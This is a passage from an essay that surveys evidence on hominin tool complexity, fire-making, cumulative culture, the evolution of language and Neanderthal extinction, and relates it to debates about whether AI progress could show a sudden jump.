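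Kanzi's hands may have caused part of his difficulty. Chimpanzees and bonobos have short thumbs relative to their fingers, which makes it awkward to grip a small object firmly. Key also notes that preparing the striking edge of a core, an innovation from about 500,000 years ago, takes more force than any earlier way of handling a core. Some improvements in tools may therefore not have been possible until hands became stronger or more flexible, even if the toolmakers could already have understood them.

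The Scientist's *Monkey Tools and Early Human Ingenuity* reports that wild monkeys in Brazil's Serra da Capivara National Park break stones, producing flakes much like those made by early humans. The monkeys were not making cutting tools, so a few sharp flakes at an ancient site don't prove that anyone meant to make them. Cut marks on bones are better evidence, and they are common at Oldowan sites.

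Some researchers think that even Oldowan toolmakers could each have worked out the technique for themselves. Others point to how hard it is to learn. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps between the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill, and found none. This is consistent with a single tradition handed down through the generations, but also with repeated invention, if the technique was easy enough that people kept rediscovering it.

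### Fire at Barnham

Evidence of fire is harder to interpret than stone tools because fires also start naturally. *The discovery of fire by humans* names two Kenyan sites, East Turkana and Chesowanja, both about 1.5 million years old, as the oldest candidates for human use of fire. Chesowanja has lumps of baked clay beside stone tools, but a natural fire nearby could have baked the clay. Even when people did use fire, they may have carried it from a burning tree or bush rather than started it themselves.

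*Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, by Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), reports that evidence of fire is rare at human sites older than 500,000 years. Their site in Israel had no visible signs of burning, and they detected signs of heating only with spectroscopy, which measures how a material interacts with light. Other sites may contain similar traces that nobody has looked for.

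Until 2025, the direct evidence that humans made fire, rather than just used it, consisted of a few dozen Neanderthal handaxes from France, only about 50,000 years old. *Earliest evidence for humans making fire* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) quotes a paper reporting that the wear on these handaxes matches that on experimental tools struck against pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks.

In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported much older fire-making at Barnham in Suffolk, England. University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) lists a patch of heated clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat, and two small pieces of pyrite, all more than 400,000 years old. The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals. The team spent four years testing whether the clay could have burned naturally. Science News' *Neandertals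 mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* adds that people lit fires there several times.

The pyrite is the crucial evidence because the heated clay alone shows only that there was a fire. The team thinks people brought the pyrite to the site and may have known it could make sparks (Nature Asia, 2025). There are only two fragments, each about two centimetres across, so the case depends on the finds taken together. Repeated fires in one place, along with pyrite that people had carried there, are difficult to explain unless people were making fire.

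The excavation at Barnham pushed back the oldest direct evidence of fire-making from about 50,000 years ago, the age of the French handaxes, to about 400,000 years ago. People may also have made fire between those dates without leaving evidence that survived. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* explains that pyrite breaks down in humid air, so most discarded pieces have probably disintegrated. We can't tell from two dates so far apart whether Neanderthals kept the skill throughout or lost it and reinvented it.

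### Counting the steps

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. A chimpanzee may learn to fish for termites from its mother, but a bicycle depends on centuries of work with metal, wheels and rubber. If cumulative culture explains human success, when it began matters as much as brain size.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, tried to date the beginning of cumulative culture by counting the steps in making a stone tool. They placed it in the Middle Pleistocene, about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago. They called each step a procedural unit, such as turning the core, striking it with a hard hammer, trimming its edge, or heating the stone so that it flakes better. They worked from published descriptions of tools. Archaeologists can often reconstruct in detail how a tool was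 made because each blow removes a flake and leaves a scar on the core.

The researchers used three baselines to judge how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. The first was the tools of chimpanzees and other nonhuman primates. The second came from experiments in which people with no experience tried to flake stone. The third came from experiments in which a skilled knapper repeatedly chose a striking point at random and removed a flake, with no finished tool in mind. The baselines ranged from one to six steps.

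| Period | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baselines | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

For 2.7 million years, stone tools were little or no more complex than the baselines used for comparison. After about 600,000 years ago, they were clearly more complex, and their complexity rose faster. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by then, about 300,000 years before the oldest *H. sapiens* fossils. This dependence may predate our split from the Neanderthals. The figures for the oldest tools come from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, and the others from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

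The random-flaking experiments show why the standard of evidence has to be so high. They produced objects that looked like handaxes, and even a prepared core from which the last blow had removed one large flake, either of which archaeologists might take as proof of a plan. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of tools from Jaljulia in Israel, treats handaxes with a similar large flake removed as evidence of cumulative culture. One such handaxe could be an accident, so the argument depends on how regularly people made them.

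Neanderthals score well on the number of steps needed to make a tool. Scientific American puts their tools at 9 to 13 steps. In his dissertation, Paige compared six Neanderthal sequences with eleven that *H. sapiens* made before 12,000 years ago. The median was 10.5 steps for Neanderthals and 10 for *H. sapiens*, whose longest sequence had 15. With so few sequences, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference between the species.

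### How firm is the date?

The dissertation was an earlier version of the 2024 study, and it dated the beginning of cumulative culture much earlier. It counted the steps in 56 toolmaking sequences, using 33 kinds of step, and compared the totals with two steps for cracking nuts, five for the longest random-flaking sequence and six for the chimpanzees' termite brush. One sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, had seven steps, one more than the termite brush. Paige therefore concluded that by about that time hominins relied on cumulative culture or were under strong pressure to evolve it.

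Two years later, Paige and Perreault required tools to be significantly more complex than the baselines, which moved the date 1.2 million years later, to 600,000 years ago. They also had more examples, since *Dataset describing presence or absence of stone tool making techniques in assemblages (2023)* notes that the dissertation used a smaller version of the data. The stricter standard seems right, because a single extra step could be an error in how someone described a tool. But cumulative culture may well have begun before its products became unmistakable, so 600,000 years ago is better read as the latest plausible date for its start.

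The dissertation also tested whether progress in toolmaking sped up. Paige assumed a single change in the rate at which record numbers of steps appeared, and estimated when it happened. Based on the original data, there was a 90% probability that the change happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. Allowing for errors in dates and step counts extended the range back to 2.7 million years ago.

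He then corrected for the fact that 44 of the 56 sequences were less than 770,000 years old. More sites give more chances of finding an unusually complex tool, even if toolmakers have not improved. With fewer recent sites in the sample, the range of possible dates for the change covered nearly the whole record, from 3.4 million years ago to the present. A date within the last million years still fitted best, but these data could not exclude a much earlier change or show how abrupt the change was.

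The loss of perishable materials also biases the record. Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have begun earlier than 600,000 years ago and left no trace. Comparisons with chimpanzees increase this bias. Researchers can watch every step of the chimpanzees' longest sequence, the termite brush, which is made of plant material, but they have only stone tools from early hominins. If *H. erectus* made a carrying net with twelve knots and a handaxe in six steps, researchers would be able to count only the steps for the handaxe.

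Counting steps also misses improvements that make a tool simpler to produce. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions the common assumption that technology becomes more complex as it accumulates, and notes that one definition of cumulative culture includes gains in efficiency. A toolmaker who found a way to get the same edge with four blows instead of six would lower the step count by using a more efficient method.

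A separate method gives some support for the Middle Pleistocene. Colagè and d'Errico scored each of their 103 innovations by the kind of teaching it would need, from watching at a distance to spoken explanation, and asked specialists to check the scores. They concluded that by at least 600,000 years ago people could deliberately explain things to each other, perhaps with gestures and some words. This is weaker evidence than the step counts because the scores are judgements about how people might have learned. Both methods also rely on many of the same kinds of tools.

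### Earlier humans and the animals around them

Tools are evidence of what earlier humans could do, but Yudkowsky demands a precursor with a tenth of our impact on the world. Three relevant studies each measure a different effect.

Søren Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, used carnivore fossils from the last four million years to test whether extinctions were linked to changes in hominin brain size, vegetation, rainfall or temperature. Large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew and as the vegetation changed, while rainfall and temperature had no detectable effect. The researchers could not separate the effects of brain size and vegetation using the fossils, so they compared living carnivores across Africa and concluded that vegetation was not a plausible cause. They suggest that hominins competed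 with carnivores for meat, possibly by driving them off their kills.

Hominins with much smaller brains than ours may already have been changing which large animals survived. One argument for this is that extinctions correlate with hominin brain size, but brain size rose over most of the period studied, so it will correlate with almost anything else that changed steadily in one direction. J. Tyler Faith and colleagues (2020) reviewed such claims in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens* and found no good evidence that early hominins caused the losses. They had earlier found that Africa's largest herbivores began to decline about 4.6 million years ago, well before the oldest stone tools, which they attributed to the spread of grassland.

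In *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (2018), Felisa Smith and colleagues examined which mammals died out on each continent over the past 125,000 years. Large species were more likely to disappear than small ones in every period they studied, and this bias was stronger than at any other time in 65 million years of mammal history. By 125,000 years ago, African mammals already weighed about half as much, on average, as mammals on other continents, which the researchers attribute to hominins having lived in Africa much longer.

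The oldest losses matter here because Neanderthals, Denisovans and perhaps *H. erectus* still occupied much of Eurasia. However, our own species had reached parts of Asia during the same period, so the losses can't all be attributed to the other species. Attributing Africa's smaller average to hominins also requires assuming that its mammals would otherwise have been as large as those elsewhere, although the continents differ in climate and vegetation. The most dramatic change came much later in North America, where average mammal mass fell from 98 to 7.6 kilograms after *H. sapiens* arrived and most of the giant species died out.

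Neanderthals may also have changed the vegetation around them. Wil Roebroeks and colleagues (2021), in *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals*, studied a lake landscape at Neumark-Nord in Germany from about 125,000 years ago. Neanderthals lived there almost continuously for some 2,000 years, butchering animals and using fire. During that time the area stayed open, while similar lakes in the region with few signs of Neanderthals were surrounded by forest.

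Cause and effect are hard to separate at a single site. Open ground attracts grazing animals, which attract hunters and also keep trees from growing back, so the Neanderthals may have come because the landscape was already open. Roebroeks and colleagues claim only that the Neanderthals contributed to its openness. But their evidence is more direct than a correlation over millions of years, because it compares neighbouring places under the same climate.

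Some earlier primates probably had more impact than any ape but far less than humans have today. If impact means the share of the planet that a species transforms, even Neanderthals had far less than a tenth of the impact of humans today. The same was true of *H. sapiens* for most of its history, only the last 4% of which includes farming. It would be fairer to compare Neanderthals with the *H. sapiens* of 125,000 years ago, and these studies do not show that *H. sapiens* changed the world ten times as much as Neanderthals did at that time.

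### Success that belongs to the group

Brain size can't explain why our species' impact grew so late. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge that groups accumulate over many generations, and that individuals are clever chiefly because they learn from others, often without understanding why a technique works.

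One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in central Australia in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people also ate, but they didn't prepare it properly. They grew weaker although they had plenty of it, and both leaders died. They had human brains and a strong reason to work out the problem, but they didn't know the preparation method that local people had developed over generations.

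Henrich also cites experiments in which chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half took the same tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging quantities, tracking objects and using tools, but far better at learning a solution by watching somebody. These results leave uncertain AI Impacts' question of whether individual humans are radically better than apes without help from their culture, because the children's brains were still developing and the chimpanzees included adults. Adult humans would do better at most of the tests, but they have all had years of cultural training.

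If Henrich is right, the gap between chimpanzees and modern people comes partly from a difference between their brains and partly from discoveries accumulated over thousands of generations. Brains still matter in his account, because chimpanzees raised by humans don't master human technology. Some change in our ancestors made it possible for them to learn so much from each other.

Culture may in turn have changed their bodies. Key describes a cycle in which better tools and hunting brought a richer diet, the diet fed a larger brain, and the larger brain allowed still better tools. The second phase of brain growth that Gingerich describes began about 700,000 years ago, close to Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture. The dates are too rough to show which came first, and there may be no simple answer if each drove the other.

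Quintin Pope used the cultural account in 2023 to argue against a sudden jump in AI. An animal learns throughout its life, and its brain changes far more often than its species' genes do, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on a good part of what they had learned, each generation began where the last had stopped. Progress then sped up enormously compared with genetic evolution, because most of what brains learned had previously been lost.

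Pope argues that AI training has no such waste to eliminate. Training changes the same parameters that the finished system uses, and much of the training material is already human culture. An AI therefore can't repeat our ancestors' jump by discovering how to keep what it learns. He allows that progress could become fast for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

Pope's argument works well against anyone who infers a jump in AI directly from the human case. But AI systems lose some of their learning too. A language model can work something out during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends, unless somebody stores the result. Yudkowsky and Soares name better long-term memory as one possible threshold for AI, and it would remove a loss much like the one Pope describes. Finding out how much useful learning AI systems now lose this way would require studying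 those systems, because fossils can't show it.

### Culture as a threshold

People who expect a jump can accept all of Henrich's evidence and still argue that culture was the threshold, because a small improvement in learning from others was enough to make knowledge accumulate faster than people lost it.

In a simple model, a group invents one new skill in each generation, and each existing skill has a 90% chance of surviving into the next. The group ends up with about 10 skills, because by then it loses as many as it invents. If the chance of survival rises to 99%, it ends up with about 100. A small improvement in learning therefore produces a large gain in skills, but the number still stops growing.

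People may also make new skills by combining old ones, which Paige regards as a main reason why human technology can grow exponentially. A spear, for example, combines a shaft, a point and a binding, each of which has other uses. If a group loses 1% of its skills per generation and each 100 skills lead to 0.9 new combinations, losses still exceed the new combinations. With 1.1 combinations, the total grows without limit. The threshold is exactly 1, where combinations replace everything that people forget.

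The model produces the effect that the reply depends on, but its growth rate is hard to reconcile with the stone tools. With 1.1 combinations, skills increase by 0.1% per generation and double about every 19,000 years. Over 600,000 years, that would mean 32 doublings, or a more than four-billionfold increase. Over the same period, the maximum number of steps in making a stone tool did not even triple. Steps measure the difficulty of one tool, not a group's whole stock of knowledge, but it is hard to believe that the stock grew four billion times while the tools changed so little.

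If our ancestors crossed such a threshold 600,000 years ago, something must have held growth back. Small groups may have kept dying out and taking their knowledge with them. Henrich argues that the number of people who can learn from each other matters a great deal, because a large population has more inventors and is more likely to keep difficult skills. He cites Tasmania, where the toolkit became simpler after rising seas cut people off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. Other researchers dispute the example, partly because the Tasmanians may have given up some tools they no longer needed.

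If population size decides whether knowledge grows, a group can cross the threshold without any change in its members' brains and fall back below it when its numbers drop. This would explain the slow and uneven record after 600,000 years ago better than a single crossing does. It would also weaken the inference from humans to AI, because a large gain would not have required even a small improvement in individual minds.

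Yudkowsky considers a related possibility in section 3.2 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on one-time gains. If our ancestors' success came largely from a step that a species can take only once, such as language, then we can learn less from their history about how much each further improvement in intelligence is worth. An AI might have one-time gains of its own, for instance because a program can copy everything it has learned to another computer, whereas people have to teach each child from the beginning. But that advantage comes from being software, and it would be just as large if our ancestors had never passed a threshold.

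## Whether modern humans made a late mental jump

Knowledge can build up faster without any change in people's brains. Some psychologists and linguists nevertheless think that the human mind changed in a way that no other species shared. If every extinct species reappeared, as Darwin imagined, psychologists could test this idea by examining all the hominins. They would find slight differences from one hominin to the next if minds changed by small steps, but a break if some ability appeared all at once, however many species they examined.

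### Relations between relations

Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagree in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as whether two objects look alike, but they argue that only humans can reason about how one relation resembles or implies another. Even pre-school children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

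In the usual test of this ability, an animal sees a pair of identical pictures (AA) and must then choose another identical pair (BB) over a mixed one (CD). If the first pair is mixed, it must choose the mixed pair. Chimpanzees, orangutans, a gorilla, baboons and pigeons have passed some version of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display is, without any idea of sameness.

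An experiment by Fagot and colleagues supports them. Two baboons and two people learned the task with arrays of 16 icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people were hardly affected. The baboons still matched identical icons but fell to chance when the icons differed. Entropy, a measure of variety, explains the baboons' errors. It is 0 for identical icons, 4 for 16 different ones and only 1 for two different ones, so an animal that relied on variety would find it much harder to tell different icons from identical ones with two icons than with 16.

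The psychologists Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming objected, in a commentary printed with the article, that if judging variety were enough to pass the matching task, rhesus monkeys should have passed it. The monkeys had learned to tell identical pairs from mixed ones, and did no worse when the displays shrank from six items to two. Yet they failed the matching task over thousands of trials, while chimpanzees trained with symbols passed it. Penn and colleagues answered that the matching task may need more processing or a finer sense of variety. That is possible, but it makes their explanation harder to refute.

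Two other critics, Michael Siegal and Rosemary Varley, complained that Penn and colleagues seemed to accept only language as proof of higher reasoning, a proof that animals could never supply. In reply, Penn and colleagues proposed experiments that need no language.

They also think that one shared component supports human language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds. They find it implausible that a single species evolved a separate mechanism for each within a few million years. In another commentary, Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers defend separate mechanisms and deny that working out what someone believes has anything to do with relations between relations. The disagreement affects how quickly the change could have happened, because an improvement to one shared component could have raised several abilities together, whereas separate mechanisms could have arisen one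 at a time.

Penn and colleagues make one of the best-known arguments for a profound difference between human and animal minds. They call the difference a "discontinuity", by which they mean a large gap among living species, not a jump in time. They attribute such gaps largely to the loss of the intermediate steps, and write that if every organism that had ever lived were still here, "there would be no functional discontinuity to speak of". Their argument does not settle how quickly our ancestors passed through the intermediate stages.

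### Language from a single change

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick have a theory that does imply a break. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they trace human language to one operation, Merge, which joins two items into a set. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), a paper they wrote with Bolhuis and Tattersall, explains how Merge works. It turns "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then joins "ate" to that set to give {ate, {the, apples}}. Because Merge can always take its own output as input, there is no longest sentence.

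Merge can also join a set to one of its own parts. In "Guess what boys eat", the word "what" opens the question but also stands for the thing eaten. On this account, "what" occurs both at the start of the question and after "eat", but speakers pronounce only the first occurrence. The theory holds that other animals have nothing like this.

Berwick and Chomsky argue that a partial Merge is impossible, since "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". They infer that a single mutation produced Merge by slightly rewiring one person's brain. Proponents date this event to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely about 80,000 years ago, according to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*.

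As evidence for the date, Bolhuis and colleagues cite pierced shells from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 80,000 years old, which they count as the earliest undisputed symbols. Both are much younger than our species. They also take the uniformity of language today as a sign that it arose recently. A child from any population can learn any language, so the ability was presumably in place before people spread around the world and has hardly changed since. But uniformity only shows that our common ancestors had the ability, which they could have inherited from a much older species.

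Dawkins has some sympathy with the theory, even though his line of mothers and daughters contains no visible break. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) quotes his view that half-recursion cannot exist and that a single mutation is "not totally implausible". Recursion is the repeated use of an operation on its own output. If a single mutation did produce Merge, then somewhere in Dawkins's line a mother lacked it and her daughter had it.

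Martins and Boeckx call this inference a fallacy. A description of what a mind computes doesn't show how many changes to the brain made the computation possible. They point out that half-counting and half-walking on two legs are also hard to picture, but that this is no reason to credit counting or walking on two legs to a single mutation. They know of no new behaviour in any species that arose from a single mutation.

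They also suggest a way to divide Merge in two. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the linked words "dog" and "chased" sit between another linked pair, "cat" and "escaped". In some Swiss German sentences the links cross, which takes more memory to keep track of. The ability to form the first kind of structure could have evolved long before the ability to form the second. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, replied that nothing justifies splitting Merge and that the proposal misunderstands both set formation and the theory of formal languages. They agreed that language as a whole must have evolved in many steps. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* makes a different objection, that linguists have packed several separate properties of grammar into Merge and so made it look indivisible.

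Even an indivisible ability can have causes that accumulate gradually. If Merge needed ten mutations, grammar could have appeared suddenly with the tenth. The first nine would have had to spread for some other reason, because they produced no grammar.

### The odds of a single mutation

Berwick and Chomsky also argue that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) tests this argument by accepting the single-mutation theory's assumptions and calculating what follows from them. The theory assumes a population of at most about 15,000 breeding individuals and a window of about 100,000 years. It also assumes that one copy of the mutation gives its carrier the whole ability, and that the ability helps people think, so the first carrier benefits even though nobody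 else has it.

In the model, the number *s* measures a mutation's advantage. People with the mutation have, on average, 1 + *s* times as many children as other people, so *s* = 1 means twice as many.

The first step is to estimate how often helpful mutations of each size occur. In a species that is already well adapted, few changes improve matters and large improvements are the rarest. Under fairly general conditions, the share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is

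exp(−*αs*),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and a larger *α* makes large improvements rarer. Data from a virus gave values of *α* between 37 and 53. De Boer and colleagues used 30, so as not to bias the result against large mutations.

Next comes the chance that a mutation spreads to everyone. Most new mutations disappear, even helpful ones, because the first carrier may die young or leave no children who inherit it. In all but very small populations, the chance of success is about

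1 − exp(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)).

The table puts numbers into both formulas.

| Advantage (*s*) | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.3 million | 33% |
| 1 | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of children is about 50 times as likely to spread as one that adds 1%, but this does not make up for its extreme rarity. De Boer and colleagues call mutations that both occur and spread "improvements". Multiplying the chance that a mutation of a given size occurs by the chance that it spreads gives the distribution of improvements. On their figures, roughly one improvement in 700 billion at least doubles the number of children.

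Finally, they ran computer simulations with a population of 1,500, adding up randomly drawn improvements until the total advantage reached 1. By their formulas, this took about 16 steps on average. Nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, between 0.1 and 0.4. The most likely history therefore involves a moderate number of mutations, some of them important, rather than one very large mutation or thousands of tiny ones.

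Time is not the obstacle that Berwick and Chomsky supposed, because helpful mutations spread much faster than those with no advantage, and several can spread at once. A mutation with no advantage would need about 6,000 generations to spread by chance through a whole population of 1,500, which is longer than the time available.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that Merge greatly increased the number of children its first carrier had. If the advantage was only 0.1, the same formulas imply that nearly one in five beneficial mutations would be at least that large. A mutation can change how someone thinks without doubling the number of children they have, so the model doesn't rule out a mutation whose benefits were modest at first. The model also uses figures from a virus, which may not apply to people.

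The gradual account also has a difficulty, because if language was useful mainly for communication, the first person with a new ability had nobody to use it with. De Boer and colleagues calculate that this makes a mutation far less likely to spread. They conclude only that evolutionary theory gives no independent reason to prefer a single-mutation explanation, and that conclusion is sound.

### Revolution or slow build-up

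The late date for Merge relies on an older idea in archaeology, that a leap in thinking called the "human revolution" produced language, art and symbols together. Most specialists believed this until the 1990s. Zwart, Peeters and colleagues (2026), in *When Neanderthals and Modern Humans Coexisted*, cite a 1993 book in which Chris Stringer and Clive Gamble claimed that Neanderthals had no culture in our sense. Stringer and Gamble have both since changed their views considerably.

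Most archaeologists now think modern behaviour built up at different times in different places. McBrearty and Brooks's *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) is a well-known argument for this view, and both Zwart and colleagues and de Boer and colleagues cite it against a sudden leap. Fossils also complicate the idea of a single origin. Martins and Boeckx cite models in which several populations across Africa contributed to our species, and evidence that people left Africa in more than one wave, beginning about 120,000 years ago.

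An undated article from Project Syndicate explains why the order of the finds matters. If the biological change that produced our species had also produced modern thinking, the earliest *H. sapiens* sites should contain the whole range of modern behaviour. Instead, pigments, long stone blades, bone tools, beads and pictures appear separately. Some vanish and return. (The article's dates are partly out of date. It puts the oldest shell beads at 75,000 years, against about 100,000 in Bolhuis and colleagues.)

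When a people adopted an invention late or never, that is poor evidence that they lacked the mental ability for it. Blades reached Australia only a few thousand years ago, although its inhabitants had always had modern brains. Farming took about 7,000 years to spread from the Near East to England, and nobody thinks the hunters of England were less intelligent than the first farmers.

If objects can lag far behind abilities, as this argument assumes, its supporters can't treat a slow build-up of objects as proof that the ability grew slowly. People could have acquired language in one step and taken 100,000 years to invent beads, engraving and painting. Bolhuis and colleagues hold a similar view, that the potential for symbolic thought arose with our species and language later triggered it. The finds count most strongly against the idea that a late mutation changed behaviour at once.

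### Reading Neanderthal minds from what they left

The Neanderthal line separated from ours roughly 600,000 years ago. If Neanderthals had language and inherited it from our common ancestor, language is at least that old, so a mutation 80,000 years ago did not create it. De Boer and colleagues cite Dediu and Levinson's 2013 reassessment of Neanderthal linguistic abilities among the evidence that language is older, and evolved over a longer time, than most people had assumed.

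The hyoid, a small bone in the neck, is the only bone of the voice apparatus. One from a Neanderthal at Kebara in Israel closely resembles ours, and a study of its internal structure and mechanics supported the idea that this Neanderthal spoke. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the bone's shape doesn't show where it sat in the neck. They accept an argument that full speech needs a vocal tract with horizontal and vertical parts of equal length, and that only *H. sapiens* has one. Neanderthals could hear the frequencies of speech, but so can chimpanzees. None of this settles whether Neanderthals had language, because deaf people have full languages without speech.

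Neanderthals had the modern form of *FOXP2*, a gene whose faults cause speech problems in people today. This removes one possible difference between them and us, but speech depends on many genes. Geneticists have also identified a short list of changes that nearly all living people share and that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. De Boer and colleagues note that nobody has linked any of these changes specifically to language. Martins and Boeckx think it unlikely that any one of them produced a mental operation directly, since genes work in networks. Interbreeding doesn't resolve the question either, because on the single-mutation theory a child with one modern parent would have inherited Merge.

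According to Bolhuis and colleagues, no one has shown that the brain's size or outer shape indicates whether an extinct species had language. A consistent difference in shape between Neanderthals and modern people would show that their brains developed differently, but linking that difference to an ability would still require evidence from living brains.

**Burials, pigments and ornaments.** Neanderthals used pigments, and there is reasonable evidence that they buried their dead. According to Project Syndicate's article, specialists still argue over whether the burials were deliberate and had symbolic meaning. Neanderthals may have decorated their bodies with pigment, but we can't tell from a lump of it why someone used it. Martins and Boeckx report that researchers now attribute many objects once credited to *H. sapiens* to other human species of the same period.

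How much such objects can prove depends on their age. Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe from about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and Zwart and colleagues describe growing interest in exchange between them in what is now France. Neanderthals who made ornaments in those years may have copied the idea from modern humans, which would still show that they could learn the custom and wanted to. Only an older ornament could show that they began it themselves. A dating error of a few thousand years could wrongly place an ornament before or after modern humans arrived.

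**Tools and fire.** Glued tools and the fire-making at Barnham suggest that Neanderthals could plan and teach. Bolhuis and colleagues don't count stone tools as evidence for symbols, because people can learn to make them by imitation. This argument is weaker for hafting, which is hard to learn by watching. Even so, skilled teaching doesn't require sentences of unlimited length.

The evidence suggests that Neanderthals had at least some of the abilities we associate with modern minds, but it doesn't show whether they had grammar like ours. The single-mutation theory is hard to refute on this point because its supporters treat speech, hearing and toolmaking as separate from Merge.

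### Why tests need living subjects

The baboon experiment shows how little a single success can reveal. When the baboons matched arrays of 16 icons, they seemed to understand sameness as people do. Their difference from people emerged only when the researchers changed the number of icons and tested the same animals again. Nobody can run such tests on a Neanderthal. An engraved bone is like the result of one trial, with no record of the instructions or the failed attempts.

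Claims about extinct minds depend on two inferences, from an object to a behaviour and from the behaviour to an ability. The second inference is usually weaker. Bolhuis and colleagues treat pierced shells as symbols, and symbols as a sign of language, though they admit this evidence is quite indirect. Someone who credits Neanderthals with language because they made glue is making the same kind of inference.

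Studying living apes can help date older mental abilities. Suddendorf points out that great apes, unlike most other primates, recognise themselves in mirrors and can work out where a hidden object has moved. Their common ancestor probably had these abilities too. But this method cannot date an ability that only humans have, since it could have arisen at any time after our line separated from that of chimpanzees.

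### What would remain if every species were alive

The rival accounts predict different results for the imaginary examination of every hominin.

| Account | What the examiners would find | What extinction explains |
|---|---|---|
| Many small changes, some shared with Neanderthals | Close neighbours all the way from early hominins to us | The empty space between chimpanzees and humans |
| Relational reasoning that evolved only on the human line, by small steps | No clear boundary, but a profound difference between the two ends | The empty space, but not the size of the difference |
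| Merge from several mutations, complete only with the last | A break in grammar, with partly equipped people before it | Part of the gap |
| Merge from one late mutation | A break in grammar with nothing in between | Nothing about the break in grammar |

The last account would, oddly, put the break inside our own species, at a mutation 80,000 years ago. For more than 200,000 years before that, people with our anatomy would have lacked Merge, just like Neanderthals. Even if Neanderthals and these early *H. sapiens* had survived, they would not fill the break. The extinct species would still fill much of the distance between chimpanzees and the first speakers.

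This is also the least well supported of the four. Its date relied on a sudden change in behaviour that most archaeologists no longer see in the evidence, and the argument that there was too little time for gradual change fails once several mutations can spread together. The remaining argument, that Merge is indivisible, would allow a sudden final step but doesn't establish when it happened. A gradual history fits the archaeology better, though its supporters cannot show that every important ability developed gradually.

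Even a sudden mental jump would not have changed the world quickly. If Merge appeared 80,000 years ago, people had complete language for almost 70,000 years before anyone farmed.

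## Why the other human species disappeared

The last Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, not long after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. Our ancestors may have displaced their relatives because they were much cleverer. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is partly a result of that mental advantage.

A species can disappear through bad luck or a change in climate, and in that case its extinction is not evidence about the minds of the survivors. Even if our ancestors displaced the other human species, a slight advantage of any kind could have been enough. Researchers have tested these possibilities mostly on Neanderthals, who left far more evidence of their last millennia than any other extinct human species.

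### Replacement by chance

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, simulated what would happen if neither Neanderthals nor modern humans had any advantage. In their model, Europe and the Levant together hold a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands, all of them Neanderthal at first. At each step a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes its place. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and has the same chance as any other band of filling the vacancy. The two species don't interbreed.

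Most of the newcomers' lines soon die out. In a Europe of 100 bands, the descendants of a newly settled band have about a 1% chance of eventually taking over the continent. But more bands keep arriving from Africa, and Neanderthals can't return once they are gone. As long as migration goes only one way, modern humans are certain to replace the Neanderthals eventually, however rarely new bands arrive.

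Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether replacement by chance would have taken too long. They assumed that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 12,000 years in Europe and the Levant. In their model, with 5,000 people in bands of 50, that is long enough if each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years.

They also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. The species with the larger population still had an advantage, and its odds of winning rose roughly with the square of the ratio of the two population sizes. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe, modern humans would have odds of nearly 4 to 1.

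One-way migration guarantees the result, so the simulation can't show that Neanderthals really died out by chance. It also takes Africa's larger population as given. Africa may have held more people because it had more habitable land, or because its people were better at getting food. Kolodny and Feldman accept that the species probably differed in ways that mattered for survival. They offer their model as a baseline for testing any claim that one species was superior.

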